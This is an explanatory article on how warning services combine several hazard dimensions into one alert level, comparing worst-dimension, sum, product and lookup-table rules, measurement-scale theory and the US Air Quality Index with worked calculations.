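# Combining several hazard dimensions into one alert level: worst-dimension, product, table and weighted rules

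## What goes into an alert level, and four ways to combine it

An alert level is a category, such as orange or "very poor", that a warning service publishes so that people know how serious a threat is. Most services assess several things to set the level. An air quality agency measures several pollutants, a weather service estimates how bad a storm could be and how likely it is, and an AI developer may test separately how much a new model could help with biological weapons and how skilled it is at cyberattacks. A rule then combines the results into one level, so two services with identical results can publish different levels if their rules differ.

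Each thing a service measures is a dimension, and the full list of values for one case is its profile. Pollutants come in different units and ranges, so designers usually convert each value to a shared scale first. The converted value is called a sub-index. *A comprehensive review of water quality indices for lotic and lentic ecosystems* (Mogane, Masebe and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of water, where dissolved oxygen seldom leaves the range from 0 to 12 milligrams per litre, while sodium can reach 1000. Sodium would dominate a sum of the raw values, so conversion is necessary here. An aggregation rule then combines the sub-indices into a score, and cut-points on the score separate the alert levels. Some rules assign the level directly, without a score.

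### Why services publish one level

The main reason to use one level is that it can trigger one set of actions. On 2 November 2026 Delhi's daily average Air Quality Index, a single number that stands for several pollutants, rose to 324. The regional air quality commission checked that the forecast showed no improvement and put Stage II of its response plan into force the same day (IANS, *Delhi-NCR pollution*, 2026). Agencies then had to sweep certain roads by machine every day and sprinkle them with water, in addition to the Stage I measures. Four days later the commission moved to Stage III, which restricts construction and demolition work that raises dust (Mufti, *GRAP-3 curbs imposed across Delhi-NCR*, 2026). A building contractor needs to know the stage, because a table of pollutant concentrations would leave the contractor to work out what to do.

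A fixed rule also makes decisions repeatable. Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology point out in *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) that when a service defines its procedure loosely, two forecasters who agree on the odds can issue different warnings. A loose procedure also makes it hard to check afterwards whether the warnings were any good.

Combining several dimensions into one alert level discards information. Three dimensions on a whole-number scale from 0 to 100 allow 1,030,301 different profiles, and a five-level system sorts them all into five levels, some of which cover cases with little in common. The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* says that many yellow warnings in the United Kingdom mean a high likelihood of moderate disruption, while others mean much worse impacts with much lower certainty. A commuter and a hospital planner might reasonably react to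 those two situations in opposite ways.

A single alert level makes most sense when the same actions suit most of the cases it covers. If each hazard needs its own response, a service can publish a separate level for each one instead.

### Parallel hazards and factors of one hazard

Dimensions relate to each other in two quite different ways, and a good rule for one can be a bad rule for the other.

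Parallel hazards can each do harm alone. Ozone is bad for the lungs whether or not the air also contains soot, and a model that can help build a pathogen is dangerous even if it is useless at hacking. Factors of one hazard do harm only in combination. The standard pair is likelihood and severity. A severe flood with no chance of happening threatens nobody, and neither does a certain flood that is too shallow to do damage.

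Flood forecasting in England and Wales involves both parallel hazards and factors that together determine risk. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* covers flooding from surface water, rivers, groundwater and the sea, which are parallel hazards because each can cause flooding without the others. The flood risk itself depends on two factors, likelihood and impact. *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* (Lattimore, Millard and colleagues, 2026) explains that forecasters place these on a matrix and read off the overall risk.

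A designer can usually tell the two cases apart by imagining one dimension at zero. If the danger disappears, the dimension is a factor. If the rest of the danger is unchanged, the hazards are parallel. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) makes the same distinction mathematically. Disjunctive functions behave like a logical OR, so the result is high if at least one value is high. Conjunctive functions behave like a logical AND, so the result can be high only if every value is high.

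### Four kinds of rule

The sub-indices of a case are x₁ to xₙ, with higher numbers meaning more danger. S is the combined score, and L is the alert level.

- The worst-dimension rule takes the highest sub-index: S = max(x₁, …, xₙ). Many water quality indices run the other way, with high numbers for clean water, and there the same idea calls for the minimum.
- A weighted composite multiplies each sub-index by a weight and adds the results: S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average; if every weight is 1, it is a plain sum.
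- The product rule multiplies the sub-indices together: S = x₁ × … × xₙ.
- A lookup table assigns a level in advance to every combination of categories: L = T(c₁, …, cₙ), where cᵢ is the category of dimension i and T is the table. It needs no score at all.

Practice varies by field, with no obvious single principle behind it. Mogane and colleagues examined 17 water quality indices, of which ten add or average and seven multiply. They found no published water index that takes the maximum. Weather services often prefer tables. Marichal insists that designers should always justify their choice of function, partly because some measurement scales don't permit addition or multiplication.

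### One example, and two ways to go wrong

In this example, three parallel hazards are each scored from 0 to 100, and any one of them becomes dangerous at 50. Case A has one severe hazard and two slight ones. All three hazards are moderate in case B and bad in case C.

| Rule | A = (90, 10, 10) | B = (40, 40, 40) | C = (90, 80, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| Mean | 36.7 | 40 | 83.3 |
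| Sum | 110 | 120 | 250 |
| Product | 9,000 | 64,000 | 576,000 |

The mean ranks B above A, although A contains a hazard far past the danger point and B contains none. When a combined level hides a dangerously high dimension like this, it is called eclipsing. It happens here because A's two low values offset its high one, which is called compensation. The problem gets worse as a designer adds dimensions. If one of n hazards scores 90 and the others score 10, the mean is 10 + 80/n. Adding seven harmless hazards to the original three therefore cuts the mean from 36.7 to 18, about half, even though the emergency is unchanged.

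The literature is unclear on whether a weighted average causes eclipsing. Mogane and colleagues list additive rules among the sources of eclipsing in one passage, but say in another that the weighted average avoids it. Case A is enough to show that the average can cause eclipsing.

An alarm set to sound when the sum reaches 100 would sound for B, where no dimension exceeds 40. This is called ambiguity, meaning that the combined level signals danger although no single dimension is dangerous. A cut-point above 120 would stop the alarm for B, but also for A, whose sum is 110. A cut-point can only divide the order that the rule produces, and the sum wrongly ranks B above A. The mean has the same problem because it is the sum divided by three.

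Suppose a designer uses the same limit for the single hazards and for the combined score. A rule avoids eclipsing if it triggers the alarm whenever some hazard reaches the limit, and avoids ambiguity if it triggers the alarm only in those cases. Together, these conditions determine when the alarm is triggered, so any rule that meets both at that limit gives the same alarm as the maximum. An average can fail only by eclipsing, because it never exceeds its largest entry. A plain sum of non-negative scores is never below its largest entry, so it can fail only by ambiguity.

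Claims that a formula avoids both defects need careful reading because definitions of eclipsing differ. *Describing water quality with aggregate index* presents a formula said to avoid both, but it counts an index as eclipsed when the index is insensitive to a single variable. The maximum is eclipsed under this wider definition, since cases A and C both score 90 even though the second and third hazards rise from 10 to 80. The narrower definition seems more useful for deciding whether to sound an alarm, but the wider one identifies a real weakness. *Using penalty functions to evaluate aggregation models for environmental indices* (2010) instead measures each defect on a continuous scale, which suits a designer who has to trade one against the other.

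### When the "wrong" order is right

So far, we have assumed that the hazards are parallel. The three numbers could instead be percentages for the steps of a single accident, such as the chance that a dam leaks, the chance that the leak then grows into a breach, and the chance that the breach then floods the town. The chance of a flooded town would then be 0.9% in case A and 6.4% in case B. Because the flood is about seven times as likely in B, ranking B higher by the product is correct, and using the maximum instead would introduce an error.

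Ambiguity is also not necessarily a defect when parallel hazards make each other worse. Fever, Kahl and colleagues (2022), in *A New Combined Air Quality and Heat Index in Relation to Mortality*, tested this for polluted air and heat in Monterrey, Mexico. They combined the two daily indices in three ways and compared how well each combination tracked deaths from respiratory and cardiovascular causes over 492 warm-season days between 2012 and 2015. For each combination, they divided the number of deaths a model predicts at the 75th percentile of the index by the number at the 25th.

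Taking the higher of the two indices gave ratios between 1.035 and 1.094, rarely better than air quality alone. Sums and products gave ratios 3 to 5% higher than air quality alone. Products that used the fine-particle index gave ratios between 1.081 and 1.126. On days when heat and pollution are both moderately high, an index that adds them may capture a real effect that the maximum misses.

The improvement is modest and comes from one hot city. The study also measured how closely an index follows deaths across its whole range, not whether an alarm would have sounded on the right days. Still, a designer would want this kind of evidence before letting several moderate readings add up to an alarm, as in case B, because that alarm is hard to defend without it.

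### Losing the order, and losing the cause

Case C is at least as bad as both A and B on every dimension, so it should never get a lower level than either, however A and B compare with each other. This requirement is called order preservation. If xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every i, then the level of x must not exceed the level of y. The maximum always satisfies this, as does a composite with non-negative weights or a product of non-negative scores. A lookup table may not, because someone fills in the cells by hand.

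Even a table with sensible alert levels in its cells can give the more dangerous forecast a lower level if its categories are poorly defined. Taggart and Wilke give an example from rainfall warnings, in which a probability below 10% counts as "unlikely" and brings no warning. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, so the service issues no warning. Another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, and the service issues a yellow warning. Yet the first forecast is worse at every level of severity, with a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, compared with 11%, and an 18% chance of at least severe rain, compared with zero. They propose redefining the columns as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse", so that each column includes the probability of all the more severe categories.

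The last defect is a hidden driving dimension, where the public sees the level but cannot tell which measurement accounts for it. Every formula in the table above gives (90, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 90) the same score. If the first hazard is pollen and the third is ozone, a person with hay fever would want to know which one is high. *A Multi-Pollutant Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) Based on Short-Term Respiratory Effects*, which favours a combined index for Stockholm, acknowledges that people may need to know whether pollen or a particular pollutant is causing the risk.

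This defect is easy to fix, because the service already has the missing information and only has to publish it. Since it issued *Air Quality Index Reporting* (1999), the US Environmental Protection Agency has required a pollutant-specific statement for sensitive groups whenever the index passes 100. The Met Office includes an impact and likelihood matrix with each warning and ticks the box that applies, so readers can see which combination led to a yellow warning. Its dual warnings, such as those for wind and rain, still carry a single colour for the combined effect, so readers have to check the text for details of each hazard.

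### The order of work

The designer first checks the measurement scales, because they can exclude a rule before anyone has a preference. The designer then chooses a rule by deciding whether the dimensions are parallel hazards or factors and, if they are parallel, whether there is evidence that they add up. The next step is to test the rule on profiles like A, B and C and on pairs in which one case is plainly worse than the other. This should happen before the cut-points are final, because if the rule ranks cases in the wrong order, no choice of cut-points will correct it. When the service publishes a level, it should also publish the dimension that determined it, or the combination of factors if no single one did.

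## Checking which rules the measurement scales allow

When a designer scores a hazard from 1 to 5, the numbers may show only order, such as that a 4 is worse than a 3. In that case the letters A to E would work just as well. If another equally valid numbering would reverse the ranking of two cases, the ranking depends on the choice of numbers. So a rule is usable only if it ranks cases the same way under every renumbering that the scales allow.

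Suppose two hazards are graded from 1 to 5 on two dimensions, with P = (4, 1) and Q = (3, 3). Q ranks as more dangerous under both the sum (6 to 5) and the product (9 to 4). If the designer keeps the five grades in the same order but renumbers them 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10, P becomes (9, 2) and Q becomes (4, 4). P now ranks as more dangerous under both the sum (11 to 8) and the product (18 to 16), although neither hazard has changed.

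The spacing in that example is deliberately odd, but the numberings people use in practice also differ enough to change the ranking. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several, including 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which reverses the ranking by sum but not the ranking by product.

| Labels for the five grades | P | Q | Sum puts first | Product puts first | Maximum puts first |
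|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | (4, 1) | (3, 3) | Q | Q | P |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | (8, 1) | (4, 4) | P | Q | P |
| 2, 3, 4, 9, 10 | (9, 2) | (4, 4) | P | P | P |
| Second dimension only: 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | (4, 1) | (3, 5) | Q | Q | Q |

The maximum puts P first whenever both dimensions get the same new labels. In the last row, only the second dimension's labels change. Its third grade becomes 5, and this reverses the order under the maximum too. The maximum depends on comparisons across dimensions, such as treating a 4 on one as worse than a 3 on the other, and these require a shared scale.

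### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How far a scale's numbers can legitimately be relabelled depends on what they mean. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) defines each type of scale by the changes it permits to its numbers.

On an ordinal scale only the order has meaning, so any relabelling that keeps the order is legitimate. For example, analysts usually code self-reported health from "excellent" down to "poor" as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, but Morreau and Weymark (2016) point out in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* that 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 would be equally valid.

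On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, but the zero and the unit are conventions. The permitted changes are x → a + bx, with b > 0. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero, so only the unit can change (x → bx). Mass is measured on a ratio scale, whether in pounds or kilograms.

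A rule can be valid on one type of scale and invalid on another. Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, compare two bodies of water. Water A contains 0.08 milligrams of phosphorus and 0.12 grams of suspended solids per litre, and water B contains 0.14 milligrams and 0.09 grams. Adding the numbers ranks B as dirtier, by 0.23 to 0.20. If the solids are also measured in milligrams, the sums are 120.08 for A and 90.14 for B, so A ranks as dirtier. Multiplying the numbers ranks B as dirtier in both cases, by 0.0126 to 0.0096 and by 12.6 to 9.6, because the change of unit multiplies both products by 1,000.

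Temperatures behave the opposite way. In another of their examples, Berlin and New York record 20 and 27.5 degrees Celsius on 15 May, then 30 and 18 degrees on 1 June. The mean rises from 23.75 to 24, and it also rises when both readings are in Fahrenheit. The product falls from 550 to 540 in Celsius but rises from about 88,136 to 88,262 in kelvin.

### Whether levels compare across dimensions

The mean works for the two cities only because they use the same unit. If Berlin reports in Celsius and New York in Fahrenheit, the mean falls from 50.75 to 47.2 between the same two days. So after identifying each scale, the designer also has to determine what the dimensions share, which might be a unit, a zero, or just an agreed ordering of levels. Any change to a shared feature has to apply to all the dimensions together, while features they don't share can change separately for each dimension.

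Ebert and Welsch (2004) applied this test to environmental indices in *Meaningful environmental indices*, and Welsch restates the results in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. They call an index "meaningful" if no permitted relabelling reverses a comparison. The table below combines their results for interval and ratio scales with Marichal and Mesiar's for ordinal scales. It covers continuous rules that preserve order, except those that give every case the same score.

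| Scale, and what the dimensions share | Permitted relabelling of dimension i | Rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, nothing shared | Any increasing function, separately | Only rules that follow a single dimension |
| Ordinal, levels shared | Any increasing function, the same for all | Maximum, minimum, median, and other combinations of maxima and minima |
| Interval, nothing shared | aᵢ + bᵢx | Only rules that follow a single dimension |
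| Interval, unit shared | aᵢ + bx | Weighted sum |
| Interval, unit and zero shared | a + bx | Weighted sum, maximum and some more complicated forms |
| Ratio, nothing shared | bᵢx | Product, with a power on each dimension if desired |
| Ratio, unit shared | bx | Sum, maximum, product and many others |

Some water quality indices try to combine temperature with pollutant loads, which are measured on a different type of scale. Welsch shows that no index can do this meaningfully from the raw measurements. A meaningful index would have to depend on the temperature alone or the loads alone.

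### Why separate scales leave one dimension in charge

These results come from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests into one ranking. In that theory, each dimension is a person and each score measures that person's welfare. Higher welfare scores are better, so a designer of hazard levels has to reverse the direction. The theorems below assume that the ranking of two cases depends only on their own scores, and that a case that is worse on every dimension ranks as more dangerous.

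Suppose each dimension has its own ordinal scale, and case x is higher on the first dimension while case y is higher on the second. Relabelling each scale separately, without changing its order, can turn this pair into any other pair with the same pattern, so the rule must give the same answer for all of them. This means the same dimension always decides when the two conflict. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) interpret Arrow's impossibility theorem similarly. If welfare can't be compared between people, they argue, the only rule left is a dictatorship.

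Measuring each dimension on an interval scale instead of an ordinal one doesn't help if each scale's zero and unit can be chosen independently. A comparison of two cases uses only two numbers per dimension, and changing the zero and unit can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. The comparison can therefore rely only on their order, as with separate ordinal scales.

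### What singles out the maximum

If the dimensions share one ordinal scale and the combined score is on that scale too, the combined score must equal one of the dimension scores. Suppose a rule gives the profile (1, 3) a score of 2, and the scale is then stretched so that 2 becomes 2.5 without changing 1 or 3. The profile is still (1, 3), so the rule still returns 2, but the relabelled score should be 2.5.

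Marichal and Mesiar's full result is that if the rule also treats all dimensions alike, is continuous, and returns x when every dimension scores x, it must always pick the value at one fixed rank, such as the highest, the lowest or the median. The scale alone does not determine which rank to use, so the designer arrives at the maximum by also requiring the rule to avoid eclipsing.

Without the continuity requirement, the relabelling test also allows stranger rules, such as the mode (the most frequent score). If ties go to the lowest value, raising the last score in (1, 3, 3) to 4 lowers the mode from 3 to 1, which violates order preservation.

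The 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers arrives at a close relative of the maximum called leximin. For hazards it compares the worst dimensions first, then the second worst if those tie, and so on. Besides a shared ordinal scale, it needs four assumptions:

- The dimensions are interchangeable.
- Any worsening of a single dimension makes a case rank as more dangerous.
- Dimensions on which two cases agree have no influence on their order.
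- The rule does not simply give priority to the mildest hazard.

The argument again depends on patterns. In (4, 1) and (3, 2), the scores of the first profile lie outside those of the second. A common relabelling can turn this pair into any other with the same pattern, so the more spread-out profile must always rank higher, always rank lower or always tie. It can't always tie, because (4, 1) would then tie with both (3, 2) and (3, 1.5), and (3, 2) is plainly worse than (3, 1.5). If it always ranks lower, the mildest hazard gets priority, which the last assumption excludes, so the worst hazard must get priority.

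The maximum ranks (90, 10, 10) and (90, 80, 80) as equal, but leximin separates them. Marichal classes leximin as a ranking procedure, not an aggregation function. It doesn't by itself produce a score that a service could apply cut-points to, but it could help the service decide which of several red alerts to deal with first.

### What singles out the sum and the product

Adding the scores requires a shared unit, so that one extra point means the same amount of extra danger on every dimension, but it does not require a shared zero. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove this with an argument they adapt from John Milnor, and two profiles with equal sums are enough to illustrate it.

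If the dimensions are interchangeable, the profiles (4, 1) and (3, 2) can be reordered as (1, 4) and (2, 3). Each dimension's zero can be moved separately, so subtracting the smaller number in each position from both profiles doesn't change how they rank. This leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the same profile when order is ignored, so the original pair must tie. The same steps show that any two profiles with equal sums tie. A profile with a larger sum ranks higher because it is worse on every dimension than some profile that ties with the other one.

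d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) show in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that if the dimensions are not interchangeable, a continuous rule must be a weighted sum with no negative weights. In outline, only the differences between two cases' scores can affect their order, because each scale's zero can be set freely. A flat boundary separates the differences that make a case more dangerous from those that make it less dangerous, and the weights give the boundary's tilt.

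The result for products follows from the one for sums by taking logarithms. If each dimension has its own ratio scale, a change of unit multiplies x by b. Since log(bx) = log b + log x, this only moves the zero of log x. The rule must therefore be a weighted sum of logarithms:

w₁ log x₁ + … + wₙ log xₙ = log(x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ)

So the ranking is the same as if each dimension were raised to its own power and the results multiplied. If the dimensions are interchangeable, the powers are equal and the plain product gives the same ranking.

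Logarithms require positive numbers. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) proves that once zeros are possible, no continuous rule can pass the test and also respond to every worsening of a single dimension. The product, for example, scores both (0, 2) and (0, 5) as zero. That is right for factors such as likelihood and severity, but a serious mistake for parallel hazards. If negative values are possible too, a single dimension has to decide everything. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of this result.

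### Where measurement stops deciding

When the dimensions share both a unit and a zero, the measurement scales allow both the maximum and the weighted sum. For three or more dimensions, the 2002 survey by d'Aspremont and Gevers limits the options to weighted sums and rules that compare either the worst or the mildest dimensions first. This result assumes that every worsening counts, that dimensions on which the cases agree have no influence, and that no dimension always overrides another. The choice between a weighted sum and a worst-first rule then depends on whether low hazard on some dimensions should offset high hazard on others, which better measurement won't settle. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) also finds that no single method meets all its conditions for a good index, and that the aggregation step affects only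 some of them.

The test rules out few lookup tables, because the cell for "likely" and "severe" contains the same alert level whether those categories are numbered 4 and 5 or 8 and 16. Marichal and Mesiar show that for two dimensions on a shared open-ended ordinal scale, only four rules return a score on that scale and remain valid under every relabelling: the first dimension, the second, the maximum and the minimum. By contrast, a five-by-five table with five alert levels can be filled in 5²⁵ ways (about 300,000 trillion), or 16,818,516 if the alert level must never fall when either dimension rises. The theorems give no basis for choosing among these tables, so the people who fill in the cells have to justify their choices.

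### Building a shared scale from harm

Applied strictly, the test rules out many indices in everyday use. Concentrations of different pollutants have separate ratio scales, so only a product of the raw values passes. But in a product, halving one pollutant cancels out doubling another, which is hard to accept for parallel hazards. Krisper objects to all arithmetic on ordinal scores, including the risk priority number that engineers get by multiplying ranks, and recommends estimating real quantities instead.

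Statistical conversion is a poor way to make different scales comparable. A designer can divide each reading by the highest on record or express it in standard deviations from the mean. Both methods produce similar-looking numbers, but Welsch notes that the reference values can change whenever new data arrive. A new record sulphur reading would lower the converted score of every earlier sulphur reading and could change how earlier years compare.

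A better reply to the purist is to build the shared scale from evidence of harm. Welsch gives the example of nutrients that over-fertilise water, where one kiloton of phosphorus has about the same effect as ten kilotons of nitrogen. A load of 5 kilotons of phosphorus and 20 of nitrogen therefore counts as 7 kilotons of phosphorus. If someone reports the nitrogen in pounds, the conversion factor changes too and the total stays the same. Rescaling one nutrient without adjusting the factor would contradict the known ratio of effects, so it is now legitimate to add the two loads.

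Air quality indices rely on breakpoints, which are the concentrations at which a pollutant's sub-index reaches set values. If each of these values, such as 100, marks the same health risk for every pollutant, the levels are comparable and taking the maximum is legitimate. Adding the sub-indices requires more evidence, because a step from 50 to 100 must then represent as much extra harm for ozone as for soot, and breakpoints that match only in order of seriousness don't establish this.

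Fixed limits also leave the test itself open to question, because doubling every number could mean either that the unit has halved, so the ranking should stay the same, or that the hazard has doubled, so a service might reasonably rank cases differently. Morreau and Weymark illustrate this with two people whose welfare is (40, 70) under one policy and (50, 50) under another. A planner might prefer the first policy for its higher total. If all welfare then halves, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), the planner might switch to the second because 20 falls below some minimum. Halving the unit would then restore the original numbers, and a rule based only on the numbers would have to switch back to the first policy, even though nobody's welfare had changed.

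Their solution is to include the scale in the rule's input, so that the minimum changes with the unit. This permits many more rules. A warning service would write "50 micrograms per cubic metre" into the rule instead of "50". Switching to milligrams then changes the limit to 0.05, while a real doubling of the pollution can still trigger a different response.

Shared breakpoints answer the purist objection, but choosing them involves a value judgement. Suppose the limits for the two bodies of water above are 0.10 milligrams per litre for phosphorus and 0.10 grams per litre for solids. Dividing by the limits gives (0.8, 1.2) for A and (1.4, 0.9) for B, so the maximum ranks B as worse, whatever units the laboratory uses. Tightening the limit for solids to 0.08 grams per litre changes the results to (0.8, 1.5) for A and (1.4, 1.125) for B, so the maximum then ranks A as worse.

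Health data can narrow the range of defensible limits, but someone still has to decide which harm the limits should equalize. Two pollutants might cause equal numbers of deaths at their limits but very different numbers of asthma attacks. d'Aspremont and Gevers place this judgement in a "preparation stage" before the rule applies, and accept that thoroughly rational people can disagree about it completely. When no index is meaningful, Welsch suggests computing a range of indices and reporting how many show an improvement. The same approach suits disputed breakpoints. If A ranks above B under some defensible limits and below it under others, the service should not present their order as a measured fact.

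## Taking the worst dimension, as the Air Quality Index does

The United States Air Quality Index (AQI) is probably the best-known worst-dimension rule. Agencies convert each pollutant's concentration to a sub-index, publish the highest as the day's AQI, and name the pollutant responsible. The procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Appendix G to Part 58*, and requires only simple arithmetic.

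### From concentration to sub-index

For each pollutant, the agency takes the highest concentration among all the monitors in its reporting area and cuts off the extra decimals. A fine-particle reading of 40.27 micrograms per cubic metre becomes 40.2, for example. The agency then finds the two breakpoints on either side of the reading and interpolates along a straight line between them:

I = I₁ + (I₂ − I₁) × (C − B₁) / (B₂ − B₁)

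Here C is the shortened concentration, B₁ and B₂ are the breakpoints below and above it, and I₁ and I₂ are the index values at those breakpoints. The agency rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The formula is piecewise linear because each category has its own straight line.

These are the breakpoints now in force. PM2.5 means fine particles, up to 2.5 micrometres across, and PM10 means particles up to 10 micrometres.

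| AQI | Category | PM2.5, 24 h (µg/m³) | PM10, 24 h (µg/m³) | Ozone, 8 h (ppm) | Carbon monoxide, 8 h (ppm) | Sulphur dioxide, 1 h (ppb) | Nitrogen dioxide, 1 h (ppb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | Good | 0–9.0 | 0–54 | 0–0.054 | 0–4.4 | 0–35 | 0–53 |
| 51–100 | Moderate | 9.1–35.4 | 55–154 | 0.055–0.070 | 4.5–9.4 | 36–75 | 54–100 |
| 101–150 | Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups | 35.5–55.4 | 155–254 | 0.071–0.085 | 9.5–12.4 | 76–185 | 101–360 |
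| 151–200 | Unhealthy | 55.5–125.4 | 255–354 | 0.086–0.105 | 12.5–15.4 | 186–304 | 361–649 |
| 201–300 | Very Unhealthy | 125.5–225.4 | 355–424 | 0.106–0.200 | 15.5–30.4 | 305–604 (24 h) | 650–1249 |
| 301+ | Hazardous | 225.5+ | 425+ | 0.405+ (1 h) | 30.5+ | 605+ (24 h) | 1250+ |

The shared scale comes mostly from law. An index of 100 usually marks the national short-term standard for a pollutant, and 50 marks the annual standard if there is one. The Clean Air Act requires each standard to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, which is a fair reason to treat 100 for ozone and 100 for fine particles as comparable. The case for comparing numbers inside a category is weaker. Because of where the breakpoints fall, one extra microgram of fine particles adds 5.6 points in the Good range but only 0.7 in the Unhealthy range, and nobody thinks it does eight times as much harm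 in the Good range.

### The 2024 revision and its day in court

EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024) lowered the top of the Good category for PM2.5 from 12.0 to 9.0 to match a stricter annual standard. The agency also lowered the top of Unhealthy from 150.4 to 125.4 and Very Unhealthy from 250.4 to 225.4, citing newer evidence on health effects.

These changes can move a day into a worse category without any change in the air. A reading of 10.0 gave an index of 42 (Good) under the old breakpoints and now gives 53 (Moderate). At 140.0, a level more typical of wildfire smoke, the index rises from 195 (Unhealthy) to 215 (Very Unhealthy). Comparing alert levels from before and after the 2024 change requires recalculating the earlier ones from the concentrations.

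The revision has survived so far, although in November 2025 EPA itself asked the federal appeals court in Washington to cancel the 2024 rule. The court unanimously upheld the rule on 26 June 2026, as Vargas (2026) explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. Industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review that decision on 28 August, according to Chemnick (2026) in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*. A coalition of states has made the same request in the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*. The 9.0 standard was still in effect in mid-November, according to Jones (2026) in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*. If the Supreme Court took the case and struck down the whole rule, the old breakpoints could return.

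### One day's index, worked out

Suppose a city's highest readings for one day are 40.27 micrograms of fine particles, 120 micrograms of PM10 and an eight-hour ozone average of 0.0785 parts per million.

| Pollutant | Reading used | Calculation | Sub-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 | 40.2 | 101 + 49 × 4.7 / 19.9 | 113 |
| Ozone | 0.078 | 101 + 49 × 0.007 / 0.014 | 126 |
| PM10 | 120 | 51 + 49 × 65 / 99 | 83 |

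The AQI is 126, which is Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups (orange), and the main pollutant is ozone.

A reviewer should redo such calculations even when they come from an official source. EPA's technical guide works through the same ozone reading and gets the right answer, 126, but a chemist pointed out a misplaced decimal point in one of the intermediate steps (Ali, 2026, *Correction in of Technical Assistance Document (EPA-454/B-24-002)*). The regulation has a more serious error. Its example converts 0.130 parts per million of ozone to an index of 206, using breakpoints that no longer appear in its table. With the current breakpoints, the answer is 226. Both values fall in the Very Unhealthy category, so the alert level is the same, but a programmer who used the example to test new software would conclude that correct code was wrong.

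Metropolitan areas with more than 350,000 people must report the AQI every day. The report must give the index, its category and the main pollutant, plus the sensitive groups for any reported value above 100. The values for the other pollutants are optional.

### Who else uses the maximum

China, India and Singapore also publish the highest sub-index as their air quality index. The United Kingdom's Daily Air Quality Index and the European Air Quality Index use the level of the worst pollutant. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, gave each AI model the score of its highest-risk category.

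Countries that use this rule set different breakpoints, so their levels aren't comparable. A day with 50 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, and no other pollutant scoring higher, scores 137 in the United States, where sensitive people get a warning, but 83 in India, where it counts as "Satisfactory".

South Korea's air quality index starts from the highest sub-index, then adds 50 points if two pollutants are in the unhealthy range and 75 if three or more are. The bonus is crude, since a pollutant just past the limit adds as much as one far past it, but it addresses a weakness of the plain maximum, which ignores every pollutant except the worst.

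### What the maximum guarantees

Taking the maximum avoids both eclipsing and ambiguity, so the AQI reaches orange exactly when at least one pollutant does. The score always equals one of the sub-indices, so we can always name a pollutant that determined it.

A harmless dimension lowers an average but not the maximum. The American regulation therefore lets an agency leave a pollutant out of the calculation if its sub-index stays below 50 for a season or a year. If the index were an average, leaving that pollutant out would raise the published number.

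When a monitor fails, the maximum of the remaining readings can be too low but never too high. In the example above, a broken ozone monitor would lower the AQI from 126 to 113, and fine particles would be reported as the main pollutant. On a day when ozone was the only problem, the AQI would indicate clean air. India guards against this by requiring data for at least three pollutants, including PM2.5 or PM10.

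### What the maximum misses

The trade-off for these guarantees is that only the highest sub-index affects the score, so profiles A (90, 10, 10) and C (90, 80, 80) both scored 90 in the first example.

This rule can understate the effect of a clean-up. If the city in the example removed every fine particle from its air, its AQI would stay at 126. If it instead brought ozone down to zero, the AQI would fall only to 113, because fine particles would then be the worst pollutant. An official judged by the AQI therefore has little reason to work on the second-worst pollutant, even if it is the cheapest to reduce.

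The daily report can leave out a danger for the same reason. In the example, fine particles scored 113, high enough on their own for an orange day, but the agency only has to report ozone. The groups sensitive to ozone are mainly people with lung disease, children, older adults and people active outdoors. People with heart disease are on the list for fine particles, so a report could meet every legal requirement without warning them.

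Annual statistics have a similar gap. EPA counts the days on which each pollutant was the main one. A pollutant that ranked a close second every day would have a count of zero, even if it had been at unhealthy levels all summer. Finding out how often a pollutant was a problem requires counting the days on which its own sub-index passed 100.

The more serious problem is that people breathe all the pollutants at once. Some health studies find that indices that add pollutants together track illness better than the AQI does. If the combined effect is large, taking the maximum understates the danger on days when several pollutants are high.

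Publishing all the sub-indices would solve the reporting problems but not the problem of joint exposure, because the public would still act on the single level.

### How false alarms multiply

With a worst-dimension rule, a false high reading on any one dimension sets off the alarm. Suppose conditions are safe, but measurement error gives each of n dimensions a 5% chance of reading above its limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that every dimension reads within its limit is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

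| Dimensions | False alarms under the maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 8 | 33.7% |
| 16 | 56.0% |

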